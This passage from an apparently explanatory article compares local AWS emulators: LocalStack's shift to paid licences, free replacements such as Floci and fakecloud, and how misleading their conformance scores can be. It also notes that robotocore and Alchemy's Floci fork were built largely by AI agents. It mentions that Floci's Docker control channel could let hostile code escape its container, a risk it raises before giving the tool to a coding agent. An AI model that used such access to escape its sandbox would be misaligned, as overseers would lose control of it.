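Tests can also miss faults that depend on timing. If an account holds $100 and two requests to withdraw $80 arrive together, a program that checks the balance for both before subtracting either will pay out $160. Tests that make one withdrawal at a time will all pass, even if they run every line of the code. A speaker in Tessl's conference transcripts, *AI Native DevCon 2026 London* (2026), keeps hearing that full test coverage is all AI-written code needs, and objects that large systems spread over many machines have faults of this kind. The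 emulator can have them too, but their usual effect there is a confusing test result.

A bank's developers could still use AWS Emulator to test their own payment code. They would need to keep real keys and customer data off the machine that runs it, and somebody would still have to read the payment code.

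## How it compares with other local AWS emulators

Developers could choose from several local copies of AWS before Amazon released its own. *Picking an OSS Alternative After LocalStack Was Archived* (Shigeoka, 2026) compares the main ones. The oldest is Moto, a free library from 2014 that imitates AWS inside Python tests. Amazon already offered DynamoDB Local, which copies only one database service.

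LocalStack followed in 2017, offering many AWS services at one local address. Neagle writes on the company's blog that LocalStack "pioneered" local AWS emulation, which slightly overstates its role, since Moto is older. Neagle also recalls that people used to ask why anyone would want a local emulator.

### The end of LocalStack's free edition

For years LocalStack offered a free, open-source Community edition and a paid Pro edition. In December 2025 the company announced that it would merge them. The founders said that accurate emulation had become harder to maintain, and that they wanted to focus more on users who sign up and less on the many who only download the program anonymously.

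LocalStack made the change on 23 March 2026. Versions released since then start only with a token from a LocalStack account, even on a build server. According to Shigeoka, the company also archived the public source code that day, so people can still copy it but LocalStack no longer updates it.

LocalStack's free plan now covers only non-commercial use. In February, paid plans started at $39 per licence per month, billed annually, according to InfoQ's *LocalStack for AWS Drops Community Edition Raising Developer Concerns* (2026). A poster shop with three developers would pay about $1,400 a year.

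Some teams learned of the change when their builds broke. In *Why I'm building a free, open-source AWS emulator*, Vieira describes fixing one of these builds and then wondering how long the team could stay on the old version.

### The free replacements

Vieira's answer was fakecloud. Other free emulators from the same period include Floci, MiniStack, kumo and LocalEmu. Most of them copy LocalStack's behavior as well as Amazon's. Floci, MiniStack, kumo and fakecloud all use LocalStack's port, 4566, so a team can sometimes switch by changing one line of its settings. AWS Emulator uses a different port.

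These projects grew quickly, by their makers' counts. MiniStack emulated more than 40 services in May and more than 56 by July, and fakecloud went from 33 in May to 105 in September. Shigeoka warns that such counts don't always reflect how fully the services are implemented.

In this table, "maker" marks a figure or description that comes from the product's own developers:

| | AWS Emulator | LocalStack | Floci | fakecloud |
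|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services | 200+ (maker, Nov 2026) | 100+, fewer on some plans (maker, March 2026) | 47 (Shigeoka, April 2026) | 105 (maker, Sept 2026) |
| How the makers check behaviour | Tests confirmed on real AWS; 69.4% pass (maker's tests, 16 Nov 2026) | Snapshot tests (maker, 2022) | 1,850+ compatibility tests (maker, April 2026) | 248,557 variants generated from API models (maker, Sept 2026); Terraform's own tests (maker, May 2026) |
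| Data after a restart | Lost | Lost unless the user saves it (maker) | Kept or lost, depending on a setting (maker) | Can be saved (maker, May 2026) |
| Terraform | Worked for Solovei, got stuck for patricet (Nov 2026) | Supported (maker) | Supported (maker, Sept 2026) | Supported (maker, May 2026) |
| Licence | CC0 | Proprietary since March 2026 | MIT | AGPL-3.0 |
| Price | Free | From $39 a month per licence (InfoQ, Feb 2026); free for non-commercial use | Free | Free |

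The MIT licence requires little more than keeping the copyright notice in copies. The AGPL is stricter, since anyone who modifies fakecloud and offers it to others over a network must publish the changes. Neither licence should be a problem for a company that only uses an emulator to run its own tests.

AWS Emulator has the longest list of services, but some rivals have features it lacks. fakecloud has an optional strict mode that evaluates IAM policies for five services, including S3 and SQS. In that mode, fakecloud should reject a ChangeMessageVisibility call from the shop's worker if the worker's policy doesn't allow it, so the developer could fix the policy before release. LocalStack also offers IAM enforcement as an advanced feature, while MiniStack doesn't enforce policies.

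Floci supports Lambda well. It downloads Amazon's official Lambda runtime images and runs the developer's function inside them, according to Quarkus, the Java project whose tools Floci uses. This requires access to the channel that controls Docker on the computer. Shigeoka points out that hostile code could use that channel to escape from its container, a risk to consider before giving Floci to a coding agent.

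Installation differs too. Willison (2026) would like AWS Emulator to be a single file that other projects could include in their tests without needing Docker. fakecloud already comes as one file of about 19 megabytes, though some of its services need Docker to run real databases or functions.

### What fakecloud's 248,557 variants check

According to fakecloud's website, the emulator passes all 248,557 of its "Smithy variants". A variant is one automatically generated version of a request. A program reads an operation's API model, fills in the fields in different ways, sends the requests to the emulator and checks the replies against the model. For ReceiveMessage, one variant might ask for ten messages and another might set a long visibility timeout.

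These checks can catch a missing field or a number where the model requires text, either of which could crash the shop's program. They cost almost nothing to run because they send no requests to real AWS. But the structured part of the SQS model doesn't include the rule that a hidden message must come back, so a queue could lose every job after its first delivery and still send replies in the right form.

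fakecloud's own documentation contains a striking example. Athena is an AWS service that runs database queries on files in S3. In May, fakecloud listed 70 Athena operations and claimed 100 percent conformance for every service it had implemented. Yet its Athena did not run the queries. It reported each one as successful and returned a single row containing the number 1. If the shop asked how many posters it had sold in April, the answer would be 1.

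Any query whose answer on real AWS wasn't 1 would expose that fault, whether in Amazon's fidelity tests or in a quick trial by hand. MiniStack, which advertised fewer than half as many services as fakecloud later counted, offered a version in May that ran Athena queries on DuckDB, a real database engine.

fakecloud does have better evidence than the variants. Its developers also run tests with AWS's programming libraries, and they run the acceptance tests for Terraform's AWS plug-in. HashiCorp, the company behind Terraform, wrote those tests for use on real AWS, so they bring in some knowledge of how the cloud behaves. They can reveal the kinds of difference that stop Terraform, such as a resource that never becomes ready. For a Terraform user, those results are probably worth more than the 248,557.

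LocalStack's method is closer to Amazon's. In 2022, LocalStack described a new framework for snapshot testing, in which developers record a correct reply and compare later replies with it. LocalStack also says it continuously validates its emulation against real AWS. Its promise that "what works locally works in production" is too strong, because Mazhar and colleagues found differences from the real cloud when they tested LocalStack.

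### Why the percentages don't compare

fakecloud's score of 100 percent and AWS Emulator's 69.4 percent don't show which is more accurate, because they come from different tests and treat missing features differently. fakecloud's score covers only the features its developers have implemented. In May its list of services didn't include EC2, one of the largest parts of AWS, and this omission didn't lower its score. Amazon's agents write tests from AWS's full models, so a feature missing from AWS Emulator can lower its score.

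The number of operations behind fakecloud's score is uncertain. Its website gives 7,508 at the top and 3,932 further down, and a September copy of its GitHub page gives 7,404. The higher figures are probably current, and 3,932 looks like a leftover from an earlier version of the website. In May the project had 2,422 operations in 33 services, or about 73 per service. With 105 services, 7,508 operations would be about 72 per service, while 3,932 would be only about 37.

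Service counts have similar problems. MiniStack and fakecloud each count SQS as one service, but in May MiniStack listed 17 SQS operations and fakecloud 23. MiniStack's list had every operation the poster shop's worker needs, but lacked others, including those that move failed messages back to their original queue.

### How much of AWS the rivals cover

By the makers' counts, the larger third-party emulators cover more than a small fraction of AWS, contrary to one argument for AWS Emulator. LocalStack's 100-odd services and fakecloud's 105 are each roughly half of the 200 or so that Amazon claims for its emulator. robotocore's developer puts Moto at about 195, though Shigeoka says only that it has more than 100.

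The claim looks better if the comparison counts API models. fakecloud counts Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, as four services because it has four APIs. Amazon says its emulator covers more than 400 API models. If fakecloud counts its other services the same way, its 105 services are closer to a quarter of AWS than to half.

The rivals cover even less of AWS if we count how fully they support each service. Bhatnagar and colleagues found that LocalStack covered many of its services only partly in 2025. But AWS Emulator also has large gaps, and it would be unfair to judge its rivals by how fully they support each service while judging Amazon by how many services it lists. For most teams, the fraction of AWS that an emulator covers hardly matters. The poster shop needs only S3 and SQS, which all of these broad emulators offer. Shigeoka recommends that teams try the requests they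 actually use on each emulator and choose by how many work.

### LocalStack's reply

LocalStack responded on 13 November, two days after Amazon's release. Neagle congratulated AWS and called the emulator a milestone for the community, but said it does not replace LocalStack. Neagle argued that Amazon's program only runs AWS services, while LocalStack sells a wider set of tools, including connections to infrastructure-as-code tools and code editors, a web page for browsing resources, and features for testing and debugging. LocalStack also emulates Microsoft's Azure and the data platform Snowflake, which Amazon has little reason to copy.

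Neither LocalStack's congratulations nor its "No" is an independent judgement. The company charges for a product that overlaps with one Amazon now gives away. It also took part in Amazon's launch. Neagle says the engineers behind AWS Emulator invited LocalStack to collaborate on the announcement, which quotes LocalStack's co-founder, Hummer.

Still, LocalStack's list of extra features is easy to check, and its resource browser would help with Solovei's complaint about the missing request log. LocalStack can also save a set-up and load it later. It is harder to tell how many customers pay mainly for the basic emulation, and those customers now have a free alternative with Amazon's name on it.

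LocalStack has since kept adding services. *LocalStack Adds Additional AWS Services to Emulation Platform for Developers* (Vizard, 2026), published on 3 December, describes an expansion for developers who build applications around AI agents and want to test them locally.

### Emulators that AI had already helped to write

Amazon was not the first to have AI write an AWS emulator. When LocalStack announced the end of its free edition, a Reddit user quoted by InfoQ suggested that developers build their own replacement, because AI agents had made this affordable.

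robotocore's developer did almost exactly that. On 6 March 2026, more than two weeks before LocalStack's change took effect, the developer asked an AI model to prepare for building a free wrapper around Moto with all of LocalStack's features. The model had a plan with 13 milestones within 45 minutes. The project's history credits "One person, one AI" and counts 77 prompt sessions and 658 commits, or recorded changes to the code.

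Alchemy's agents have repaired about 30 services in their copy of Floci. The company wanted to contribute these repairs to Floci, but decided that its agents produce them faster than any maintainer could reasonably review, so it keeps a separate copy.

AI's share of the code in the other free emulators is less clear. fakecloud added 72 services in about four months, which suggests but doesn't prove that coding agents wrote much of its code.

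Both robotocore and Alchemy's copy of Floci started from an existing emulator, which made their job easier than Kiro's. Willison counts 29,684 commits in AWS Emulator's first three weeks (about 1,400 a day), 45 times robotocore's total.
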